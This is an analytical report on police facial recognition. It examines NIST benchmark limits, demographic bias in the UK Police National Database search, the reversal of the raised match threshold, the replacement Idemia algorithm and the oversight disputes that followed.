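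Some American groups go further. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* opposes any use of the technology as a police investigative tool. The association counts at least six wrongful arrests in four years, all of Black people. It also expects police to use face recognition disproportionately on Black, Brown and poor communities with a history of over-policing, which could happen even if error rates were equal across groups. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned for San Francisco's 2019 ban on face recognition by city agencies. Its *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), submitted to the federal government, also describes civil rights problems with other biometrics and predictive algorithms.

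Other groups want a pause. In December 2025, after the report that police had known for over a year about bias in the national face search system, Liberty (2025) called on the government to stop the rollout of facial recognition until it had put safeguards in place. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, also asks for a halt in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. Big Brother Watch complains in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation.

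These groups disagree about what would justify ending a pause. Liberty wants Britain to follow the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. Statewatch warns against that model because it considers the act's safeguards vague and easy to get around.

A shortage of test methods could also lead to a pause. The Policing Project says no standard protocol exists for testing face recognition in operation. A state that required one before use would therefore be imposing a moratorium until somebody wrote it. The group would avoid this by letting agencies hire independent experts in the meantime.

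### Where the views overlap

Nearly everyone agrees that a face search match alone should not lead to an arrest. In joint guidance, the US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security recommend that police use face search results only as leads and look through the top candidates before focusing on one.

Support for some independent testing is also broad. Liberty, which would prohibit many uses, wants a new regulator to require rigorous tests and set thresholds for the uses that remain. In a December 2025 factsheet, the Home Office required independent bias tests for algorithms that it supplied or funded. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, extends this to any technology used by law enforcement, which must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race. This still falls short of the Policing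 Project's demand, because a laboratory can test an algorithm for bias without seeing any force's images or reviewers, and the announcement does not mention testing those.

Police leaders do not all take the same side. Murray, who warns about falling behind, also backs JUSTICE's proposal for a standards body, saying "the cost of inaction is too high". The Major Cities Chiefs Association's *FRT in Modern Policing* (2021) is guidance from American big-city chiefs, written with support from vendors. It advised police not to use real-time facial recognition surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery, no live biometric surveillance*. On that point, the American chiefs were closer to Liberty than to the British forces now expanding live facial recognition.

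The Council on Criminal Justice's task force also combines testing with refusal. Its framework screens out prohibited uses before covering how to evaluate the rest, and the task force tells agencies to "[b]e prepared to say no".

Jorgensen and colleagues found a similar mix when they asked 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess 13 uses of AI. Small groups rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. All three groups that rated live facial recognition chose medium, which meant police could use it in specific contexts with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated predicting individuals' future offending called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself rather than how it was implemented. The organizers recruited mainly through a police program on racial disparities, so the participants do not represent the police or the public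 as a whole. But the result suggests that people who would reject one AI tool outright may be willing to judge another by its test results.

### The factual questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no measurement will settle it. Liberty would oppose facial recognition at protests however well it performed. But the groups also disagree about six questions of fact, and the answers could change some people's minds.

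Relying on benchmarks makes sense only if laboratory scores predict accuracy in police work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* says errors occur about once in 1,000 attempts in NIST's evaluations, depending on conditions. It adds that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, for identifying people from surveillance images. A force could estimate its own accuracy from the benchmark if the drop is predictable, but each force needs its own test if the drop varies widely between forces.

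Testing is worthwhile only if agencies act on bad results. Wilding and Boffey report that a stricter search setting had reduced bias, but British forces persuaded police chiefs to reverse it because it produced fewer leads. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," said Pete Fussey, who had observed the Metropolitan Police's early trials. If forces often respond this way, a requirement to test will protect few people, and the case for prohibition is stronger.

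The dispute over human review is about whether reviewers catch the software's errors. Erickson and Merkle attribute the known wrongful arrests to the people who handled the leads, and regard the software as sound. The Policing Project counts those people as part of the system, so it sees their failures as a reason to test the whole system. Both sides need to know how often reviewers accept a wrong match, and how often that mistake goes uncorrected during the rest of the investigation.

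For some tools, it is unclear whether anyone can measure accuracy, because there is no complete record to check the results against, such as a list of every shot fired in a city. JUSTICE contrasts one gunshot detector's claimed accuracy of 97% with a figure of 14% from an independent review, a gap so large that the two numbers probably measure different things. If testers can't create a reliable record, even by firing test shots, a rule requiring proof of accuracy will either keep the product out or let agencies accept it based on a figure that means little.

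The argument about delay depends on the tools being useful, because police lose little by waiting for a test of a tool that barely helps them. The NPCC's figure of six million hours saved is a forecast, and a critic quoted in the New Statesman points out that a single live facial recognition deployment takes about 15 officers, so any saving is debatable. Participants in the workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues were also skeptical that AI would bring meaningful improvements.

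The last question is whether the rules are binding. The New Statesman also reports the view that, without a unifying law, the safeguards promised by Police.AI, the national center for AI in policing, amount to self-regulation. Under the government's November 2026 plans, a new watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Under existing guidance, police must tailor each live facial recognition watchlist to its purpose. Yet Liberty found that every watchlist the Metropolitan Police used in 2025 held between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no variation across London. Lists of similar length could contain different names, but a regulator would have to examine them to find out.

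## Whether laboratory benchmarks predict accuracy in police work

When vendors and police cite an independent test of face recognition, they usually mean one of NIST's. These tests rank algorithms reliably, but they are much weaker at predicting how often a particular force's searches will go wrong, because few of the test photographs resemble the stills that detectives work with and no person reviews the results. This limitation matters most when the person being sought is not in the gallery of photographs being searched.

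### How NIST tests an algorithm

Taking part in NIST's tests is free and voluntary, and companies that submit nothing have no score. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it as a black box on photographs it keeps secret. The Federation of American Scientists considers it especially unlikely that developers have tuned their algorithms to these photographs, because the collection is large and private. NIST then publishes each algorithm's error rates. Developers can submit new versions, once every three months in the one-to-one track. The results table for that track lists 451 algorithms, one per developer, according to Neurotechnology, a company that competes in it.

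The one-to-one track checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does, while the one-to-many track searches a gallery, as police do. NIST scores these searches both with a threshold ("identification") and without one ("investigation"), where the right person only has to rank high enough, usually first. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* reports that, on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, the company's algorithm had a miss rate of 0.65% for identification, with a false positive identification rate of 0.3%, and 0.13% for investigation. The company could honestly advertise the same algorithm as 99.35% or 99.87% accurate. *NIST Symposium*, a 2024 slide deck by Grother, Ngan and Watson, lists what to ask about a claim like "99.5% accurate": at what rank, with how big a database, and at what false accept rate.

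The tests began with the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) evaluations of 1994 to 1996. NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) followed, with six rounds between 2000 and 2017, and then became a continuous program. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) replaced it in July 2023. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the best algorithms failed to match 79% of pairs of photographs of the same person in 1993 and 1% in 2006, although part of that improvement came from better photographs.

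NIST's pictures are more varied than critics sometimes suggest. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people, plus three smaller sets of less constrained ones. The one-to-many track now also includes side views, pictures from self-service kiosks, and photographs taken ten or more years apart. Grother, Ngan and Watson call it a misconception that the images are all high quality, and show webcam photographs from the southern US border that NIST searched against mugshots. Paravision's *Introduction to NIST FRVT*, a vendor's guide, presents the webcam test as a simulation of police work. It is probably the still-image test closest to police work, but a person at a border post stands near the camera and knows it is there, while a shoplifter may be ten meters away and looking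 down.

NIST also cleans its test sets. NIST (2021) removed stray images from the mugshot test, including side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. Grother attributes some of the remaining errors, the high-scoring false matches in the mugshot gallery, to twins, siblings and people whose records appear under two identities. The best algorithms may therefore match portraits slightly better than their scores suggest.

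### Results by type of image

In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and in searches that compare border photographs with visa photographs. The company had cut its errors in the visa test by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The announcement gives no error rates. Figures from other sources show how strongly the rate depends on the picture:

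| Search | Misses | Algorithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot against 1.6 million mugshots | 0.05% | Best, 2025 | Federation of American Scientists |
| Mugshot against 12 million mugshots | 0.12% | Best, about 2023 | Neurotechnology |
| Webcam-quality image | 7 times the rate for high-quality images | Best, undated | Policing Project |
| Kiosk photograph against visa photographs | About 3% | Best on mugshots, March 2026 | Federation of American Scientists |
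| Adult against a photograph from their early teens, ten years older | 15.5% (women), 22.3% (men) | Clearview AI, 2024 | Grother |

The rows come from different years, algorithms and thresholds, so their figures can be compared only roughly. Even so, the same technology misses one person in 2,000 in good conditions and about one in five when the only reference picture of a man was taken when he was 13. None of these searches uses a still from a security camera.

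The best-performing algorithm also changes with the type of image. In the February 2023 results, Idemia did best on 12 million mugshots, SenseTime on webcam pictures, and CloudWalk on side views and kiosk photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. A force that mostly searches with poor images could therefore pick the wrong product if it chose the one that did best on mugshots. Paravision notes that leaderboards typically rank algorithms by the visa and border test, which has little to do with detective work.

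### Differences between groups of people

In December 2019, NIST published a study of how error rates vary by race, sex and age. For gallery searches, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that white men had a false positive identification rate of 0.3%, 3% or 30%, then compared the other groups' errors at the same threshold. NIST called the choice of white men arbitrary. Using the same threshold for every group was sensible because police normally use one setting for everybody, so the results show how much error rates can differ between two groups at a single setting.

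NIST has continued to test new algorithms for these differences and finds fairly small gaps in misses and much larger ones in false positives. Grother, Ngan and Watson trace the two kinds of error to different causes. Misses often come from bad photography, since dark skin reflects less light and an underexposed picture loses detail. For one competitive American algorithm, the miss rate in one-to-one tests ranged from 0.16% to 0.54% depending on the person's country of birth. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, when an algorithm has not learned to tell apart the faces of a particular group, and their rate can vary a thousandfold. Better lighting would help reduce misses, but a force needs a higher threshold or a different algorithm to reduce false positives.

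The Federation of American Scientists examined the one-to-one results from March 2025. The top algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Across the ten best algorithms, the average false positive rate was 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

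These ratios are less reliable than they look. The federation warns that there is less data on narrow groups such as West African women over 65, and that dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise. If visa records in some countries more often carry the wrong name, NIST will also count correct matches there as false. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation in a personal communication that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5, but the federation gives no data to support this figure. The difference between 1.5 and 23 is a good reason for a force to measure the gap on its own system.

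Gallery searches show large gaps too. In Grother's results for one search algorithm, set to a nominal false positive rate of one in 500, the actual rate was one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The federation compared successive versions of some leading algorithms and found that some developers had reduced the bias substantially while others had made it worse, so a buyer can't assume that a more accurate new version is also fairer.

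### What changes when police run the search

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, blur, resolution and other conditions within which face recognition should work. One version allows the head to turn or nod by only five degrees. The Policing Project says police have searched with much worse images, including grainy security footage and artists' sketches.

Researchers struggle to measure accuracy on such pictures because there are no large collections of them with known identities. NIST came close in 2017 with a prize contest that used photographs of people who were not cooperating or didn't know about the camera. The best algorithm missed 22% of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The software has improved greatly in the nine years since, so the figure is a poor guide to today's products, but it shows how much worse algorithms of that period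 could do on difficult images than on portraits.

Because of this shortage, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, generated artificial faces and degraded them in controlled steps, varying contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution one at a time. In each of 256 runs, they searched a gallery of 167 faces with 167 probe images, about half of which showed people in the gallery. Misses rose as image quality fell, most steeply with blur and low resolution. Error rates were generally higher for women and Black people, and the gap in misses widened as quality fell.

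False positives, by contrast, mostly peaked when the pictures were close to their original quality, probably because a badly blurred face doesn't look much like anyone in the gallery. If that were true of police software, a poor image would usually produce no result instead of a wrong one. But Cuellar and colleagues also saw many false positives with low contrast or excessive brightness, and Grother shows an example in which a 32-by-24-pixel image gets a high score against a different person. The two results may differ because the software differs. Cuellar and colleagues tested only one open-source algorithm on a small gallery, so a force shouldn't assume that its own product will return no result when an image is poor.

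Cuellar and colleagues still conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions. Their comparison doesn't support that. They compare a false negative rate of 0.06% for face recognition with 7.5% for fingerprints, but the face figure comes from NIST's one-to-one tests and the fingerprint figure from a study of latent prints, the kind left at crime scenes. A fair comparison would use crime-scene images for both.

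Some police have edited the image before searching. Cuellar and colleagues cite a documented case of an officer copying facial features from high-resolution pictures and pasting them onto a poor photograph of a suspect. The software then searches for a composite face that matches no real person, so no benchmark score applies to the result.

The gallery may also be much larger than NIST's. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan covered 49 million photographs. If an algorithm has a false positive rate of 0.3% with 12 million faces and follows the formula for gallery size given earlier, its rate at the same threshold would be about 1.2% with 49 million. With the 70 billion images that Clearview claims to hold, nearly every search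 for a person who isn't in the gallery would return a stranger, so the threshold would have to be far stricter.

In research that Argueta and colleagues review, a larger gallery raised the scores of the best-matching strangers but barely changed those of true matches. Adding people to the gallery has much effect only if they are from the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so doubling the number of men barely affects searches for women.

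The researchers ran their own experiment to test whether these closer lookalikes also fool witnesses. They had 104 students study a man's face by sorting photographs of him from photographs of other men, then view a lineup of six pictures one at a time. In most of the lineups, the man was absent and the "suspect" was the most similar stranger an algorithm had found in a gallery. Students picked this stranger in 8% of these lineups when the gallery held 500 images, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held 24,000.

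The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The experiment used eight target faces, all of Black men. The largest gallery also came from a later version of the photo collection, so some of the jump between 5,000 and 24,000 images may reflect a difference in the data. Argueta and colleagues also report that larger galleries made witnesses more confident in their mistakes. The evidence for that is weaker, because average confidence with the largest gallery was clearly higher than with 5,000 images but not significantly higher than with 500.

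An agency's software settings can affect accuracy as much as its images do. The ACLU tested Amazon's face recognition service on members of Congress, and the service matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a product with an unsafe default and too little guidance was dangerous. Both were right, and a police department that keeps the default threshold would get similar false matches.

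A benchmark score also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Rank One Computing, a Denver company, reduced its miss rate in NIST's one-to-many tests from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023, according to Grother, Ngan and Watson. Both figures are for a gallery of 1.6 million with a false alarm rate of 1%. A police force still running the 2018 software in 2023 would have missed about a hundred times as many people as it would expect from the company's latest score. Upgrading takes some work, because the force has to convert every photograph in its gallery into a new template.

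The installed product may differ from the tested one in ways other than age. Grother, Ngan and Watson compare one algorithm that needs 148 megabytes of memory with another that needs 5.6 gigabytes. A vendor could reasonably submit its most accurate version to NIST and sell one that needs less memory to customers with less powerful computers.

Finally, NIST's search ends with the candidate list, before anyone reviews it. A better algorithm may not improve the whole process by the same amount. Argueta and colleagues describe a study in which more accurate software made the examiners' task harder, because the wrong faces on its lists looked more like the right one.

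### Whether the best algorithms make these gaps unimportant

One reply is that the leading algorithms can now cope with bad pictures, and Grother's slides support this. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using photographs taken between 2003 and 2021. In some he was in shadow or looking sharply up or down, and in one he was in full profile. The algorithms generally ranked the portrait first with a high score, and only three photographs caused serious problems. With one, the portrait ranked first but with a low score. With another, only one algorithm found it, at rank 15, and with the third, none did.

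The multiples in the table are also less alarming than they sound, since seven times a miss rate of 0.05% is only 0.35%. If a force has a current, leading algorithm and a moderately poor picture of someone in its gallery, the search will probably succeed in most cases.

Grother's demonstration covers one adult man, though, and adult men are the easiest people to recognize. Grother also limits the claim that face search succeeds to cases where the algorithm is recent and among the best, the image is unaltered and within the capture envelope, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the person is in the gallery. A force can check most of these conditions before it searches, but not whether the person is in the gallery, because that is part of what it is trying to find out.

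Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches, half of them for people who are not in its gallery. With a miss rate of 0.05% and a false positive rate of 0.3%, it would probably miss nobody in the gallery and get one or two false candidates. Those rates depend on a strict threshold. Without one, all 500 searches for absent people would return strangers, however accurate the algorithm.

More accurate algorithms may return strangers who look more like the person being searched for. Grother, Ngan and Watson describe a search of 12 million mugshots using a picture of Ngan's sister. The gallery included Ngan but not her sister, and ten algorithms ranked Ngan first. They did well at finding a similar face, but in a criminal case the result would have pointed police to the wrong sister. Ngan's similarity score was weak, so a suitable threshold might have removed her from the list.

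Better algorithms have largely dealt with one problem, failing to find people whose photographs are in the gallery. They have done less to reduce false leads, which depend heavily on the threshold, the gallery and the reviewer. Nobody has measured how well the current leading algorithms perform on a large set of real police images with known identities, so the evidence supports neither the claim that they have solved the problem nor the claim that they fail badly on such images.

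### What a NIST ranking supports

A NIST result is good evidence that one version of an algorithm outperformed others on a particular type of photograph. It can also serve as a minimum standard, since software that struggles with clear mugshots is unlikely to do well on security footage. Grother writes in his slides that the benchmarks measure absolute and relative performance, and that they are not certification or procurement.

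Vendors draw broader conclusions from the benchmark results. IDEMIA Public Security says the benchmark evaluates "real-world scenarios", including law enforcement investigations, and that its own high fairness ranking lets users be confident of complying with "the most demanding AI regulations". But the fairness result is about false positives in a laboratory, and does not cover a police force's own gallery, its searches or how it uses the results.

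ROC, another vendor, presents its first place in matching mugshots to mugshots as "industry-leading accuracy in law enforcement". That inference is reasonable for one police task, checking whether someone who has just been arrested is giving a false name, because officers are then comparing two mugshots. The ranking is much weaker evidence of accuracy in searches that use a picture from a shop camera.

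The choice of picture can also affect accuracy more than the choice between high-ranking algorithms. In the test with 12 million mugshots, the best algorithm missed about five fewer people per thousand than Neurotechnology's. For the best mugshot algorithm of March 2026, replacing the mugshots with visa and kiosk photographs added about 30 misses per thousand. A department choosing between two strong products may gain more from better cameras, or from a rule against searching with very poor images, than from buying the higher-ranked product.

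A buyer can check a vendor's claim more easily by asking which NIST submission it refers to. NIST gives each submission a label, such as "idemia_010", and publishes its results by image type. The buyer can then ask whether the product contains that version, look up its results for webcam and side-view images, and find out what threshold produced the advertised figure. If the vendor can't say which version it is selling, the buyer can learn very little about the product from the ranking.

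## What police do with a test that finds bias

In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the face search in the Police National Database was more likely to return wrong candidates for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The public heard about the test in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to report that police had tried a stricter setting and then abandoned it. Those documents and the published test results give an unusually full picture of how police responded to a fault in a tool they already relied on.

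### From the upgrade to the warning

The database went live in 2011. The government created it after an inquiry into the murders of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended a national system for sharing police intelligence. The database gained face search in 2013 and an upgrade of the Cognitec software in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

In a 2022 Home Office test, the upgraded search returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but it produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied across racial groups. The upgrade was still the better choice because the older versions had similar problems and found fewer people. But the results were also a reason to measure the differences. In late 2023, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to do this, while also working to increase the number of searches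 significantly.

The Home Office supplies the system, but the forces that use it have their own legal duty to consider how it affects different groups. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in *Police* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, that the Home Office commissioned the test so forces could check they were meeting this duty.

The laboratory shared its draft findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to Jones's answer of January 2026. Police chiefs heard about the bias in September and ministers in October. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report on December 4, 2025, the same day it opened a consultation on new facial recognition law. It had received the draft 21 months earlier.

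### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory designed its test to compare groups, using 401 volunteers. The gallery held about 30,000 images from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. To measure false positives, the laboratory left each volunteer's own photograph out of the gallery, so any image that scored above the threshold showed someone else.

With no threshold, the software found people who were in the gallery almost equally well in every group. Its false positive rates differed much more. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The false positive rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

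Suppose police run 1,000 searches in each group for people who are not in the gallery. At 0.80, fewer than one of the searches for white people would return a stranger, compared with 40 for Asian people, 55 for Black people and 99 for Black women. The same calculation at the other thresholds gives these numbers:

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
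| 0.85 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | Fewer than 1 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

These rates come from a few hundred people. The rate for Black women is an average over 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The white rate has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as would happen if one volunteer produced all the white false positives. Any claim that the software is "100 times" worse for one group than for white people is therefore very unstable. There is still clearly a gap, because differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests if the groups' true rates were equal.

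### Why a quoted rate depends on the setting

The same software can look extremely biased or perfectly fair, depending on the match threshold. At 0.80, searches for Black people return false results more than 130 times as often as searches for white people. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to about four but widens the gap from 55 extra false results per 1,000 searches to 394.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed people in some ethnic groups more often than in others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A threshold of 0.85 was a good compromise on the laboratory's pictures. At that setting, the software found at least 96% of the people in each of the three groups, and the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant.

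The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and rises above that only at lower thresholds. If the Home Office took its figure from these results, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The false positive rates in everyday use would then be about the same as those at 0.80, or higher, and it would be hard to defend the Home Office's statement that the bias appears only "in a limited set of circumstances".

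The laboratory points out that the risk of a false match in this kind of search falls on the stranger in the gallery, who may become a suspect, and not directly on the person in the probe image. To estimate who these strangers would be, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked strangers but about 1% of the arrests. Asian men made up 27% of the strangers and 7% of the arrests, while white men made up 29% of the strangers and 69% of the arrests.

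The evenly balanced gallery probably exaggerates these gaps, because a group with more faces in the gallery gets more false matches. The Home Office says police can search about 19 million custody images. If these have the same demographic mix as the arrest figures, about 13 million show white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test, and about 190,000 show Black women, roughly six times as many. The false positive rate would therefore rise much more for white men than for Black women. The test is good evidence that the algorithm is worse at telling Black women apart, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is in the real database.

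### The threshold goes up and comes down

After the warning in September 2024, the NPCC ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The council reversed its decision the following month, although it acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias. Police were running about 25,000 searches a month, so they ran roughly 350,000 more between the reversal and the Home Office's publication of the test.

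The fall from 56% to 14% is far larger than the loss of true matches in the laboratory, where even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of them. Perhaps most of the candidates that police lost were the wrong people, in which case the change did little harm. But stills from security cameras probably score lower than the laboratory's sharp photographs even when the match is genuine, so the higher threshold may also have removed many of the right people. The laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality and that users may need to adjust the threshold. The change probably removed both wrong and right people, and whether the reversal was justified depends largely on which group was larger.

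### How many of the lost candidates were useful

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold meant that about 10,500 fewer searches returned a possible match. If 1% of those lost results included the right person, police lost about 100 identifications a month, and their operators avoided checking more than 10,000 lists that didn't include the right person. If the share was 10%, police lost about 1,000 identifications a month, which would be a serious loss even if only a few were in murder or rape cases.

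Scottish figures give a rough idea of the share. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) reports that Police Scotland searched the national database 3,813 times in the year to March 2024, before the threshold changed, and got 57 matches or leads, a rate of 1.5%. This is compatible with the Home Office's figure of over 99% because that figure covers only searches for people who are in the gallery and comes from tests with good photographs.

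If the Scottish rate applied everywhere, 25,000 searches would produce about 375 leads a month. Even if the higher threshold had eliminated all of them, they would make up less than 4% of the 10,500 lost results, and the rest would have been useless to investigators. This calculation doesn't show how many of the 375 leads would have remained, because a genuine match from a dim, blurred picture may score lower than a stranger in a clear one.

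Scotland may also be unrepresentative. The commissioner found that its custody photographs were low quality, which makes true matches harder to find, and that Police Scotland removes pictures of people who were never convicted. London's Metropolitan Police ran more than 31,000 searches in the same year and may have had more success. Police Scotland's staff were convinced that the searches were useful, but the force did not collect the data needed to assess this.

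Wilding and Boffey attribute the reversal to the fall in possible matches and to complaints from forces. Neither shows how many of the lost matches were correct. Police could have estimated this from their own files by taking a few hundred cases in which other evidence later confirmed who was in the picture, repeating each search at both thresholds and counting how often the right face disappeared at the higher one. They could also have considered a compromise, such as using the lower threshold only for the most serious crimes.

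### The police defense and the objections

In March 2026, Jones told Parliament that a chief constable, acting on the NPCC's behalf, sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office gives no guidance on what it should be. The Home Office and the NPCC both rely on human review to make the search safe. A trained operator and an investigating officer must look at any possible match, and officers must find other evidence before they act. After the test, police reissued the training and guidance on these checks, and the NPCC updated its equality assessments.

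This defense has some merit, because a false candidate does little harm if the operator rejects it. But the laboratory left human reviewers out of its test, so it didn't measure whether review corrects the bias. Police inspectors later found that some investigators did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on a match, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

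The lack of reported wrongful arrests is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out people whom officers questioned and then cleared. When Parliament asked for an estimate of how many people police might have misidentified because of the bias, Jones did not give one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the home secretary, asked how the government was tracking such cases. It cited allegations of wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, including one that arose after the laboratory's report.

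In December 2025, a member of the House of Lords said the police should stop using the algorithm until it could be improved. The minister replied that facial recognition was a useful tool in the meantime, according to Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology*. One of the minister's examples, a missing person walking past a facial recognition van, involved live recognition, which police could have kept using while they suspended searches of the national database.

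The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias about a week before the Home Office published the test. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

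The officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales also objected. Their joint statement, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues, described "a concerning in-built bias". They complained that police had known about the failures without telling the communities affected, and said policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance*. They also said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", as Quinn reported in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

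Secrecy probably affected the decision as well as public trust. The forces that complained about the higher threshold would benefit from the extra leads, but nobody represented the people in the gallery, who would bear the risk of false matches. If the ICO had known in September 2024, it could have asked for evidence that the lost leads were valuable before the NPCC restored the old setting. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, similarly concluded that meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of research.

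### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office held an open competition to replace Cognitec's algorithm and chose one from Idemia, partly on the basis of its own tests of the bidders' software, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia evaluation. The laboratory then tested the Idemia algorithm on the same volunteers' pictures.

In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software ranked the right face first in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. The lowest score for a genuine match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, on a different scale from Cognitec's. Any threshold between those two scores found everyone and returned no strangers.

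The new software's false positive rates also differed less between racial groups when the laboratory lowered the threshold enough to produce errors. Its overall rate was then 2.0%, with 1.5% for white volunteers and 2.4% for both Asian and Black volunteers. Cognitec's software had an overall rate of 2.7% at its 0.80 threshold, but the rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times that for white volunteers. With Idemia's software, Black women still had the highest rate, at 3.8%, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant at that threshold.

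The Home Office said in November 2026 that the new algorithm was "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The laboratory's results support only the narrower claim that the algorithm has a fair setting for sharp photographs and a gallery of 180,000. A gallery 100 times larger may contain strangers who score above 3,051, and a blurred still may give a genuine match a score below 3,981. If the scores of strangers and genuine matches overlap in real use, police will again have to choose between more leads and fewer false matches.

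The police could also make that choice as before. The Home Office says in its summary that the police can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". In March 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether the police had to stay within the settings that show no significant bias. Six days later, Jones said that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, which suggests that it had imposed no such limit.

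The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test it in operation early the following year. In March 2026 Jones said the test would happen "in the coming months", and mentioned a £26 million commitment to the new national system. By November the Home Office was saying forces could start rolling out the algorithm in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

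Updating the existing software might have helped sooner. The national database uses version 5.5 of the Cognitec product, and the current version is 5.9. A company manager said that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and "significantly minimized bias", according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory could easily check the vendor's claim about its own product by running the same 7,427 searches on version 5.9, as it did with Idemia's algorithm.

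### Two tests of live facial recognition

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in the Bridges case that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its live facial recognition system for bias. In August 2021, the Metropolitan Police received Home Office funding to test its NEC software, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2023). The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6. At that setting, the software would falsely match about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, Computer Weekly reported.

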